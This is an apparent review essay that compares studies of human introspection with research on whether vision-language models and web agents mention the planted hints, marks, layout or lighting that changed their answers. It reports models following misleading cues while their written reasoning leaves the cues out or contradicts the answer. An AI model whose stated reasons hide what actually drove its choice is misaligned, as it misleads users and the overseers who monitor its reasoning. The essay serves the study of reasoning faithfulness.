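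Neither side of this disagreement claims that people can report the early stages of seeing. Newell and Shanks exclude the visual system's calculations of properties such as size and distance from what they call decisions. Nisbett and Wilson thought it would be absurd to ask people how much they had relied on converging lines when judging depth. So the dispute is mostly about influences that people could in principle name.

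### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. Three times out of the 15, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

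Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at once, or 26% counting those they claimed to have noticed later. In the remaining cases they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this "choice blindness". Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) followed up the work in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, and a second experiment with 80 people gave a similar detection rate of 27.5%.

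Johansson's team also compared explanations of real choices with explanations of swapped ones, and found no significant differences in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. They inferred that people may be constructing their explanations even when nobody has tricked them, but the similarity alone does not show this. Participants were looking at a face and describing what was attractive about it in both cases, so an accurate memory and an invention could easily sound alike. The similarity does mean that a listener cannot tell from the wording whether an explanation is true.

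Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, asked whether better questions would help. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, using the same photographs. For one of the three swaps, the interviewer left the card face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how they had known they had decided, but never asked "why" and avoided suggesting answers. The student turned the card over only after this interview.

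Students detected the swap in 80% of the trials with an interview (20 of 25) and in 33% of those without one (16 of 48), counting late detections. Immediate detection rose from 10% without the interview to 32% with it. Students without the interview mostly explained their choices by listing features, such as a smile, while those with it described what they had done, such as looking at the whole face and then "zooming" in on the mouth.

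The study was small, and the interviewer knew which cards had been swapped. The interviews also gave students much more time to remember the faces and kept the wrong photograph out of sight. But the main limitation is that detecting a swap shows only that someone remembers which face they chose. A student could remember it perfectly and still be wrong about what made it attractive, and nobody could check whether the zooming had happened or had affected the choice. The experiment does show that people may retain information that a quick "why?" fails to bring out, so a poor answer to one question is weak evidence that the information is missing.

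### When describing a face makes it harder to recognise

Putting an experience into words can also interfere with memory of it. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Those who described the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up. This effect is called verbal overshadowing. A common explanation is that the description includes only the features that are easy to name and then interferes with a richer visual memory.

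Later studies found smaller effects, averaging about 12%, and there were signs that journals had been more likely to publish positive results. In Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), *Registered replication report*, many laboratories repeated the experiment, each following a plan it had registered in advance. Participants watched the original 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals, and later looked at a line-up of eight faces. They also spent 20 minutes on a crossword.

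The timing of the crossword mattered. In the first round, 31 laboratories accidentally put the description before the crossword, the reverse of the order in the study they meant to copy. People who had described the robber were only 4% less likely to identify him. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the experiment with the crossword first, so that participants went straight from the description to the line-up, the difference was 16%. The researchers had decided to run the second round before they analysed the first, so the first result did not prompt the change.

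Verbal overshadowing is therefore a real effect, although it is smaller than first reported and depends on timing. It is less clear that the effect reflects damage to memory. The robber was always in the line-up, and participants could answer "not present". Describing him may have made some people more cautious about choosing anyone, without making his face less familiar. The guided interviews about attractive faces also show that talking at length about a visual experience does not always make recognition worse.

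In experiments on self-report, asking for a description may change what the description is meant to measure. Researchers can reduce this problem with people by having one group describe what they saw and another group only try to recognise it. The problem is easier to avoid with a model, because an experimenter can run the same model on the same image twice and ask a different question each time.

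### People who knew what mattered to them

The most encouraging evidence about human self-knowledge comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025). Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. In another version, participants chose between films.

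With 100 choices per person, the researchers could estimate how each individual had decided, which was not possible in the study of the job applicant. They looked for the attribute weights that together best explained a participant's choices, and compared them with the weights the participant reported. They also allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only the most important attribute.

The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Excluding them and the smaller share who did the same for films lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A group of 147 decision scientists and other specialists had predicted an average of 0.44 for homes, and only three of them had predicted 0.80 or higher.

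Morris and colleagues also showed each outside observer all the choices that one participant had made, and paid the observer for guessing that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. This is a tougher comparison than in the job applicant study, where observers saw only brief descriptions of the facts. The gap suggests that participants were not relying only on general beliefs or on watching their own behaviour.

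The participants' advantage in accuracy doesn't prove that they were introspecting. They might have remembered earlier decisions about where to live, or had well-founded beliefs about their own tastes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance across participants, and none of the personal differences the researchers measured explained much of the variation.

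The results can be reconciled with the stockings study. People seem able to report the weight they gave to features they deliberately considered, but much less able to report the influence of incidental features such as the order of the options. Morris and colleagues listed every attribute by name in a table and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Someone may know that they cared about the size of a home without knowing that warm light in a photograph made one home look more inviting. The study by Morris and colleagues also shows that general beliefs are not the only source of self-knowledge. Similarly, some language models can report preferences that researchers trained into them.

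### What a fair test requires

Newell and Shanks say that a test of whether someone is aware of an influence should be immediate, relevant, sensitive and reliable. Most of these criteria also apply to questioning a model.

A test is immediate if the question comes during the choice or straight after it. People forget what they saw, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to become more stereotyped the longer they waited to give them. A model can keep an image in its input, so it doesn't have to forget it the way people do. But if the model has already written a justification, a later answer may just repeat it.

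To be relevant, a question must ask about whatever affected the choice. Newell and Shanks give the example of experiments in which people learn to recognise strings of letters that follow hidden rules. The participants cannot state the rules, so researchers have often concluded that they use the rules unconsciously. But many participants may just be judging whether a new string resembles one they remember. If so, their inability to state the rules isn't evidence about their self-knowledge, because they never used the rules. Researchers could make the same mistake with an edited photograph. A model that denies being influenced by a new border might be right if its answer changed because adding the border slightly shifted the picture.

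Free report is often not a sensitive enough test of awareness, because people may be aware of a feature without thinking it worth mentioning or knowing how to describe it. A forced choice between given answers can reveal more. Bargh's team checked for awareness in a separate experiment by asking people mostly general questions straight after the word task. Only one of 19 participants showed any awareness that the words related to old age. When Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in 2012, they asked people to choose among pictures of an athletic person, an Arab person, a disabled person and an elderly person. Participants who had read the words about old age were more likely to show awareness of the theme than those who had not.

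The options in a forced choice do not have to be words, so the method is especially useful for influences without names. An experimenter could show two versions of a texture and ask which one had made a product more attractive. But the options can suggest an answer, or one may look like a more plausible cause. Doyen's team dealt with this by asking the same question of people who had not seen the prime. Free report is also necessary, because in ordinary use nobody will supply the options.

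Irrelevant pressures can make a test of self-reports unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A model can have similar biases if its training rewarded answers that sound reasonable. One check is to ask about a feature that had no effect, as the power-saw experiment did. If people or models say this feature influenced them as often as they say so about one that did, their agreement is very little evidence that they can report real influences.

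Even an accurate answer may be only a good guess, so an outsider should try to answer the same question. A demanding version of this test gives the outsider all the inputs and choices, as Morris and colleagues did, and rewards accuracy. They also suggest making guessing harder by using a subtle visual cue that changes how people choose in a way nobody would expect. General beliefs about what makes a home attractive would then help little, and if people could still describe the change accurately, that would be difficult to explain without introspection.

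## Do vision-language models mention the image cues that change their answers?

Researchers can test vision-language models in much the same way as the stockings study. They add an irrelevant cue to a question or its picture, check whether it changes the model's answers, and look for any mention of it in the model's chain of thought. This way, nobody has to ask a leading question afterwards. Models tend to mention cues in a picture less often than comparable cues in text, and some hardly ever mention them.

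### How to plant a cue

Balasubramanian and colleagues took their 100 questions from CV-Bench, a collection of visual perception tests. Each question asks which object is nearer the camera. In one, option A is a pillow marked with a red box and option B is a desk marked with a blue box. Judging depth is fairly hard for these models, so a cue can change their answers.

The researchers made two versions of each question. In one, the cue favours the right answer, for example in an added line that reads "According to me, the answer is (A)". In the other, it favours the wrong answer. They ran the model on both versions and calculated the accuracy gap, which is its accuracy with the helpful cues minus its accuracy with the misleading ones. A model that gets 74 of 100 questions right with helpful cues and 60 with misleading ones has a gap of 14 points.

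If a model is right on both versions of a question, or wrong on both, that pair adds nothing to the gap. Suppose the model is right only with the helpful cue in *a* pairs, and only with the misleading cue in *b* pairs. To check that a gap was not due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which computes (*a* − *b*)² / (*a* + *b*). If the cue has no effect, this number exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty. With 100 pairs, *a* = 20 and *b* = 6, the gap is 14 points and the result is about 7.5, so the cue passes. With *a* = 9 and *b* = 3, the gap is 6 points and the result is 3, so it fails. The researchers analysed a model's reasoning about a cue only if the cue had passed the test for that model.

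A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then labelled the reasoning "relied", "discarded" or "unmentioned". "Relied" meant that the vision-language model credited the cue in its text, giving it as at least part of the reason for its answer. The researchers used only the *a* pairs, where the answer had moved in the cue's direction, to calculate how often models credited a cue.

In some of those pairs, the answer probably changed by chance. In the first example, the cue is unlikely to have caused the six changes in the opposite direction. If random changes are equally common in both directions, about six of the 20 changes towards the cue were random too. A model that credited the cue every time it changed the answer would then score about 70%, so it is safer to compare these rates with one another than with 100%. But random changes cannot explain a rate close to zero.

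### Three cues in the text and three in the picture

The six cues formed three rough pairs. The researchers wrote a suggested answer in the question or on the image. They marked an option with asterisks or drew a thicker box around an object. They also changed which option came first or which object was on the left.

They tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. Four of them (Alibaba's QVQ, OpenAI's o4-mini, and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5) had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which strengthens reasoning that leads to correct answers. Two others had learned to reason by imitating worked examples, and the remaining six had no special training in reasoning.

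The eight models trained without reinforcement learning almost never credited a cue, even when it had a large effect on their accuracy. The four models trained with it were less affected by the cues and credited them much more often. But they still credited a hint in the question more often than a hint on the image, and asterisks more often than a thicker box. They hardly ever credited the thickness of a box or the left-right position of an object.

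The most useful comparison is between the two written hints, because both suggest an answer in words. A model that can read the hint on the image has the words it needs to report it. The models reported the hint less often when it was on the image, so a lack of vocabulary cannot fully explain why they don't mention image cues.

Showing the models more examples of a cue did not help them report it either. In some runs, the researchers put 25 solved questions before the real one, with the cue always pointing to the right answer. This increased the cues' influence on the models trained by reinforcement learning, but all the models acknowledged the cues about as often as before. The researchers could not run this test with image cues on many of the openly available models because those models do not handle several images well.

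These figures probably miss some mentions, because OpenAI provided only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning and the researchers had to prompt Gemini to include its reasoning in its answer. In Young's later tests of text hints, 12 openly available reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of their changed answers, depending on the model. The low rates for image cues in the older models may therefore not apply to current ones.

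### When the reasoning contradicts the answer

A model's reasoning can show signs of a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. In one example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, a model describes a refrigerator as looking smaller and more distant than a door, then concludes that the refrigerator is closer. They call this "inconsistent" reasoning and found it more often when the cue pointed to the wrong answer.

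Some models explained the reversal. One argued that a desk could not be closer than the pillow, then wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. Models trained without reinforcement learning more often switched answers without explanation. A reader could tell from such a response that something other than the stated reasons had influenced the answer, even if they didn't know what it was.

This makes inconsistency a promising warning sign for influences without names. GPT-4.1 had to be given the cue's name to check whether the reasoning mentioned it, but it could check for contradictions using only the question, the options and the reasoning. However, contradictions were less common with image cues than with text cues, so the method works less well for the cues that models are also less likely to mention. Contradictions may be rarer with image cues because a thicker box changes how near an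 object seems from the start, so that the model describes the scene wrongly and then reasons consistently from that description. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### More mentions and more mistakes

Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested whether models that mention a cue are less likely to be misled by it. They used drawings of coloured polygons. A question might ask for the colour of the eight-sided shape and offer five options. The researchers suggested a wrong colour with marks on the drawing, a written hint, or both, but did not change the colours of the shapes.

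Without any cues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 50 of 100 such questions correctly. The main comparison uses only those 50, which makes it easier to attribute later errors to the cues but leaves out the questions the model found hardest. With only the marks, the model chose the endorsed wrong colour on 44 questions (88%), and in 40 of these cases (80% of the 50 questions) its explanation did not mention the marks. With both the marks and a text hint, it made this error on 49 questions (98%), but its explanation failed to mention either cue in only six cases (12% of the 50).

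But in 35 of the 49 errors the model mentioned only the text hint, in three only the marks, in five both and in six neither. It therefore mentioned the marks in 8 of 49 errors (16%), compared with 4 of 44 (9%) when the marks were the only cue. Counting a mention of either cue would show a much larger improvement, from 9% to 88%, even though the model still rarely mentioned the marks.

The researchers ran the same comparison on three other small models and on photographs in which they had recoloured objects. The table shows how often each model chose the endorsed wrong answer and, in brackets, the number of errors in which it mentioned no cue.

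| Task and model | Questions | Errors with marks only (silent) | Errors with marks and text (silent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polygons, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 (40) | 49 (6) |
| Polygons, Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 (2) | 24 (0) |
| Polygons, InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 (4) | 33 (0) |
| Polygons, Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 (7) | 16 (11) |
| Photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68 | 19 (19) | 57 (49 or 50) |
| Photographs, Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 0 (0) | 8 (2) |
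| Photographs, InternVL3.5-8B | 41 | 12 (12) | 27 (14) |
| Photographs, Gemma3-4B | 26 | 8 (7) | 24 (23) |

InternVL mentioned the marks in 27 of its 31 errors on the polygons with marks only, so small models can report an image cue that misled them. On the photographs, it mentioned them in none of its 12 errors. All four models together made 39 errors on the photographs with marks only, and they did not mention the marks in 38 of them. How often a model mentions cues in simple drawings may therefore be a poor guide to how often it will mention them in photographs.

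In 11 of 12 sets of results, models were less likely to resist a cue if they mentioned it, although most of these differences could be due to chance. This does not show that mentioning a cue makes a model follow it, since models might be more likely both to mention and to follow a conspicuous cue.

The evidence for the drop in silent errors is stronger than the evidence for the rise in errors. The researchers singled out the comparison of 50 questions in retrospect, and the rise from 44 to 49 errors could be due to chance, given all the other comparisons they made. The text hint also differed from the marks in several ways, since it gave the model a second recommendation and was probably easier to mention. The researchers never asked the models to identify the marks, so it is unclear whether a model that didn't mention the marks could have described them.

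### Newer models and a direct request

Rahimiakbar and colleagues also tested three newer commercial models, none of them its maker's strongest, using misleading marks and text together. On questions about artistic style and visual similarity, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna followed the cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned either cue in those 19. Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5 followed them in 19 of 21, but mentioned at least one in 15 of those cases. With the polygons, gpt-6-luna was misled on 12 of 34 questions and did not mention a cue in six of those answers. Google's gemini-3.5-flash-lite was misled on 20 of 42 and mentioned a cue every time. The recoloured photographs misled gpt-6-luna on none of 48 questions and claude-haiku-5-5 on two of 49.

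Newer models therefore still follow planted cues without mentioning them, at least on some tasks. These results do not show how often the models mentioned the marks in particular, because an error counted as acknowledged even if the model mentioned only the text hint. The samples are also small, and the researchers used different procedures for different models, so the figures cannot be used to rank the companies.

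In another set of runs, the researchers told models to give their visual evidence first and to acknowledge any cues. On 40 of the polygon questions, Qwen2.5-VL's silent errors fell from six to none, but it still made 39 errors. On 65 of the photographs, errors rose from 54 to 62, and the number in which the model mentioned a cue fell from seven or eight to two.

Asking for both evidence and acknowledgment reduced silent errors in four of 12 combinations of model and task, increased them in five and left three unchanged. Because the prompt made both requests at once, the results don't show which request had which effect. A model told to mention cues may still leave one out.

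### What the activations held when the text was silent

When a model doesn't mention the marks, its activations may still show their effect. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes, a technique that copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on a polygon drawing with misleading marks and took the activations from just before it gave its answer. They inserted these into a separate prompt that contained no image or reasoning, then measured how much probability the model gave to the wrong option that the marks indicated.

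This raised the probability of the wrong option by 38.5 percentage points for Qwen2.5-VL, 48.5 for InternVL and 8.3 for Qwen3.5, compared with activations from unmarked drawings. The probability also rose when Qwen2.5-VL had changed its answer without mentioning the marks, from an average of 20.7% to 46.5% across 13 such cases.

The activations may have held only a preference for an answer, so the test doesn't show that the model had information about the marks and withheld it. When the researchers inserted activations from a different drawing, the model sometimes favoured the letter that had been endorsed there, even though that letter now stood for another colour. If only a preference for option C remained by then, the model could have reported little about where the preference came from. The technique also tests a single moment, and information about the marks could have been available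 earlier.

### Missing objects and chest X-rays

Marks and boxes are artificial cues that a model has no good reason to rely on. Other tests remove something from the image that may matter to the answer. Menzat, Süss and colleagues published one in 2026 that, according to Rahimiakbar and colleagues, compares a model's explanations and predictions after removing visual evidence. Süss's diploma thesis, *Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations for Vision Language Models* (2026), describes an automated test that removes whole objects from images. Süss applied it to seven models, using questions about how a sentence relates to a picture.

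The explanations were generally faithful by this measure, with consistent exceptions. Models may therefore be much better at reporting visible objects that are relevant to the question than at reporting irrelevant marks, but the tests differ in too many other ways to be sure. Süss also found that explanations were more faithful when models answered first and explained afterwards, which counts against the idea that reasoning written before an answer must be a better guide to what caused it.

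A faithful explanation should also leave out details that didn't affect the answer. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) tests this by editing the details an explanation cites, and reports substantial gaps in faithfulness across 120 examples and several models.

A doctor may rely on a model's explanation when deciding whether to trust its answer about a medical image. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about chest X-rays, altering either the text or the image. The text cues changed the models' explanations more than the visual cues did. On causal attribution, one of three aspects of faithfulness scored, commercial models averaged 25.0% and openly available models averaged 1.4%, although some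 of the latter answered just as accurately.

Moll and colleagues scored the explanations automatically and compared the scores with the judgments of four radiologists. For attribution, the automatic scores agreed with the radiologists about as well as the radiologists agreed with one another. They also found that a model could acknowledge an added cue and still give an explanation that was not properly based on the image.

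### Unfaithful, or only incomplete?

All the planted-cue results depend on treating an unmentioned cue as a failure. Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning that omits a cue may only be incomplete, and they point to other signs that it is connected to the answer. Their experiments use only text, but the argument applies equally to images.

One of their tests replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning had some effect on it and passes the test. In many settings, more than 20% of the reasoning texts that didn't mention a hint passed, and for one small model up to 60% did.

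Another test separates two routes by which a hint could affect an answer. Let *x* be the question without the hint and *x*ₕ the question with it, and let *c* and *c*ₕ be the reasoning that the model writes in each case. The function *p* gives the probability of the hinted answer:

- direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)
- indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the hint is left out but the reasoning it produced is inserted. If that raises the probability from 10% to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. So the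 reasoning helped produce the answer rather than only justifying it afterwards.

This is good evidence that the text affects the model's answer, but that may be largely because the text contains an answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and supplied reasoning it had written earlier. The model answered three correctly when given reasoning it had written under the influence of the cues, and 30 when given reasoning it had written about the same pictures without cues. It answered 38 correctly when given only the answer from the run without cues, but just one when given the reasoning from that run with the answer removed. Reasoning can thus change a model's answer without describing what led the model to it.

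Zaman and Srivastava found that repeated tries bring out more mentions of the hint, but a figure of nearly 90% over 16 tries is compatible with a model that usually leaves the hint out. A model that mentions a hint 13% of the time will mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time. A reader normally sees only one text, and when they took one text per question from their small models, at least 80% of the texts omitted the hint in every setting. Their detection method missed most of the mentions that human readers found, although the results of the other tests held up when they excluded every text that used the hint's wording.

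Others have partly accepted the distinction. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) classifies the omission of hints as incompleteness, but still treats incompleteness as a kind of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) agree that reasoning need not describe every internal computation, but say it must include every causally important factor. They reply to Zaman and Srivastava that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous, even if tests with hints exaggerate it. They also warn that a high rate of mentioning hints proves little about the rest of the reasoning.

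The dispute matters less for whether models do report image cues than for whether they could. If a cue changed the answer, an account that leaves it out omits what the reader most needed to know, whatever we call the omission. But Rahimiakbar and colleagues' figures don't include variation between repeated tries, so they cannot rule out that a model would sometimes mention the marks if it tried again. Zaman and Srivastava found that repeated tries produced more mentions of the black squares, the hint most like a visual mark, in Qwen-3-32B, a larger model trained to reason, but made little difference in most of the other models.

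### How many of the cues were hard to name?

None of the cues planted in these experiments was hard to name. A written hint, a thicker box, an object on the left and a mark endorsing an option all have short descriptions. So do the objects that Süss removed, and the backgrounds and gender that affected models' answers when Balasubramanian and colleagues asked them to classify birds and hair colour. The thickness of a box is the hardest to describe, because a line can be thicker by any amount, but a report can be useful without giving the amount.

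The questions about artistic style come closer to testing influences that have no natural description, because the legitimate evidence, such as brushwork or the general look of a painting, can be difficult to describe. The planted marks still had names, though, and the researchers scored only whether the models mentioned those marks. The results therefore cannot show how well a model can explain what made two paintings look alike.

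The paired questions and the significance test would work equally well for a cue without a name, such as a slight change in the texture of one of the two objects. The judge's search for mentions is the only step that requires a phrase describing the cue.

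## Do web agents' reasons mention layout, colour and lighting?

The ordinary styling of a web page, such as the colour of a panel or the light in a photograph, can influence models without any planted cue. Two experiments from 2026 found that such styling can have large effects on what models choose. It is much less clear whether models can report those effects. The evidence is indirect, because no published study appears to have scored whether a model's reasons name the ordinary styling that changed its choice.

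### One item in 48 styles

A web agent is a model that operates websites, often by looking at screenshots and giving the coordinates of its next click. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, tested four agents on saved copies of five real pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news on NPR. Three were openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (UI-TARS, GLM-4.1v and Qwen3-VL), and the fourth was OpenAI's computer-use agent. Larger or newer agents may behave differently.

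The researchers asked each agent to find the best item on the page. The agent saw one screenful at a time and could scroll up and down before clicking. The researchers made 48 versions of the first item, varying its background, font, size, position and amount of blur but keeping its text and function the same. They ran each version 50 times.

Seven bright background colours raised clicks on the item by 11.7 percentage points on average. Larger cards (the panels that hold an item's picture and text) also seemed to get more clicks. Compared with a card at 0.8 times the normal size, clicks were 12% higher at 1.2 times and 20% higher at 1.5 times. Moving the item down the page reduced clicks. OpenAI's agent clicked it in 36.4% of trials when it came first and 0.8% when it came last. These agents favoured the first few items, unlike the shoppers in the stockings study, who favoured the last pair.

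Blurring the whole card by a single pixel cut clicks by OpenAI's agent from 36.4% to 6.4%. Blurring only the picture usually had a much smaller effect, probably because the text stayed readable. An agent has a sensible reason to avoid an item it can't read, but not to prefer an orange background.

Some of these effects are better supported than others. When Yu and colleagues compared each version with the original across agents and sites, the orange background had a statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.0008), but the largest card (*p* = 0.08) and a green background (*p* = 0.11) did not. The green background still raised GLM's clicks from 28% to 77%, so a colour may strongly affect one agent but have little effect on another. They also ran about 50 of these tests, so two or three would probably fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance.

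### Mentioning the item without mentioning its colour

Yu and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each agent's reasoning mentioned the restyled item. The table compares how often the reasoning mentioned the item with how often the agent clicked it.

| Agent and version of the item | Clicked | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI, orange background | 49.6% | 66.8% |
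| OpenAI, cyan background | 48.8% | 64.4% |
| OpenAI, dark blue background | 47.3% | 79.0% |
| OpenAI, last on the page | 0.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM, original | 28.0% | 41.4% |
| GLM, green background | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| GLM, moved to the page header | 14.0% | 92.0% |

The orange background raised clicks by OpenAI's agent by 13.2 points but mentions by only 2 points. With five sites and 50 trials on each, both differences have a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could easily explain the rise in mentions but is unlikely to explain the rise in clicks. The dark blue background raised clicks by a similar amount and mentions by 14 points.

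Yu and colleagues interpret the overall pattern in terms of attention, with styles that attract clicks generally attracting mentions too. GLM's results fit this interpretation poorly. Moving the item to the header more than doubled its mentions but halved its clicks, while the green background nearly tripled its clicks without raising its mentions. If both rates cover the same trials, GLM clicked the green item without mentioning it in at least 37% of them.

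None of these figures measures whether the agent reported the influence. The judge checked whether the agent named the item in its reasoning, such as a particular Holiday Inn, but not whether it mentioned the item's colour. The instructions also told agents to begin their reasoning each time by listing and describing every item on the screen. A mention may therefore show only that the agent followed these instructions, and is weak evidence of why it chose the item.

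The measure could miss an honest report, because the judge received the item's name and the agent's text but not the screenshot. If an agent had written "I'll take the one in the green panel", the judge could not have identified it as the restyled item.

A better measure would start from how often colour changed the agent's choice. If the orange background never deterred OpenAI's agent from clicking an item, it caused 13.2 of every 49.6 clicks on the orange item, or about 27%. The same calculation for GLM and the green background gives about 64%. An agent that could perfectly identify the causes of its choices would cite the colour in roughly those shares of its explanations. The researchers could compare these shares with what the agents wrote by asking a judge a different question about the existing reasoning texts, without rerunning the agents.

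### Editing photographs until they win

Yu and colleagues chose which background colours to test, and those colours have names. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) instead ran an automated search for changes that would make a photograph more appealing to a model. They used 100 images for each of four tasks: choosing a product, a house, a hotel or a job candidate. The candidate pictures were synthetic.

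Their main method starts with two edited versions of the same photograph, which an image generator produces from a general request such as "Make this hotel space more appealing to travelers". The rest is a contest:

1. Three judges, all running Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each choose between the two versions. They see each pair in both orders, and a vote counts only if the judge picks the same picture both times.
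2. The judges explain what would have made them choose the picture they rejected.
3. A language model uses these explanations to propose several new edits.
4. The image generator makes the new pictures, and the one that does best against the current winner becomes its next opponent.

The contest ends when the votes are about even or after 30 rounds. Cherep and colleagues then showed the results to nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from five companies. The models only had to choose between two pictures.

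The method infers a model's preferences from its choices. It assumes that each picture has a hidden score *U*, and that the model chooses picture *a* over picture *b* with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*))). If the model chooses *a* in 75% of comparisons, the gap between the scores is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. As with planted cues, researchers can measure the effect of a difference between pictures without having to describe the difference.

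Averaged over the nine models, the original photograph won about 28% of its comparisons with other versions, the first edit 55% and the final edit 70%. The final edit's win rate was between 67% and 73% for every model.

People responded in much the same way. Of the study's 154 participants, 64 compared original, first and final versions of the pictures. With the main method, the originals won 29% of their comparisons, the first edits 59% and the final edits 66%, although the difference between first and final edits was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). So a model swayed by these pictures may still be choosing what a person would choose.

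### Better photographs or better hotels?

Cherep and colleagues told the image generator to keep the underlying object, building or person the same. In a check of all 400 pairs of original and final pictures, raters usually matched the original to its final version. Both raters got the match wrong for only 11 pairs, ten of which showed people.

Some edits changed what was in the image, even though the subject stayed recognisable. They added marble tables and velvet armchairs to hotels, and pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens to houses. They also replaced job candidates' casual clothes with suits and showed some products open, with cash and credit cards inside. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between presentation and substance is fuzzy and that some of these changes could rationally make an option more attractive.

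A model that says it chose a house because of the pool may be giving a true and good reason, if the pool exists. Changes to sunset lighting are closer to the influences at issue here, because they give no information about the house itself. The experiment usually combined both kinds of change in one picture, so we can't tell how much of the overall shift each caused.

### Putting the winning edits into words

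To find out what the successful edits had in common, Cherep and colleagues had a vision-language model compare each original image with its final version and describe the differences. A program grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The language model then repeatedly summarised the summaries until a handful of themes covered all 100 images in a task.

For houses, the themes included twilight skies with lit windows, lush gardens and the removal of power lines. For hotels, they included warm light, plants and luxury furniture. For job candidates, they included suits, smiles and office backgrounds, and for products, furnished rooms in place of plain backgrounds.

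These themes came from comparing pictures, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with photographs of chicks, so they are an outsider's account of the edits and not drawn from the models' explanations. They also describe only what changed, not whether the changes affected choices. To test that, the researchers turned the themes into written instructions and had the image generator apply them to the original photographs in one step.

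For hotels and houses, the resulting pictures did better than the simple first edits and almost as well as the full search. For job candidates, they did slightly better than the full search. For products, they did worse than the simple edits, perhaps because instructions that suit a backpack don't suit a bed. When each type of product had its own themes, the pictures won 59.2% of their comparisons and the simple edits won 55.9%, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.1). On photographs that the search had never used, instructions based on the themes beat the simple edits in three of the four tasks.

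This is fairly good evidence that ordinary phrases can capture much of what influenced the models. It is weaker evidence about any single theme, because the image generator's instructions applied all the themes for a task together. Those instructions also ruled out "small superficial adjustments", which the request for the simple edits did not, so some of the improvement may have come from bolder changes of any kind.

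The themes may also leave something out. Cherep and colleagues tried two other search methods and compared the final pictures from all three. One was based on TextGrad, an existing technique that uses a language model's written criticism to revise a text. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL chose pictures from the main method in 77% of their comparisons, and pictures from the TextGrad version in 13%. Yet the themes for the two methods were broadly similar. Both gave houses twilight skies and greener gardens, and both put job candidates in suits.

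The themes do not explain the models' strong preference. The difference may be one of degree, such as more dramatic lighting or a larger garden, or it may lie in details the language model left out when it condensed 100 descriptions into a few lines. People did not seem to share the preference. When 50 people compared the final pictures, those from the main method won 52% of the time and those from the TextGrad version won 51%.

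### Did the judges' reasons make the edits work?

The judges' explanations are the closest thing in this experiment to a self-report. They informed the edits, which changed the judges' choices. If a judge's explanation is that warmer light would have changed its choice, and warmer light then does change it, the explanation seems to contain some information about what influences the judge.

However, the explanations can't account for most of the rise from 28% to 70%. About two-thirds of it came from the image generator's first edits, which it made before any judge had commented.

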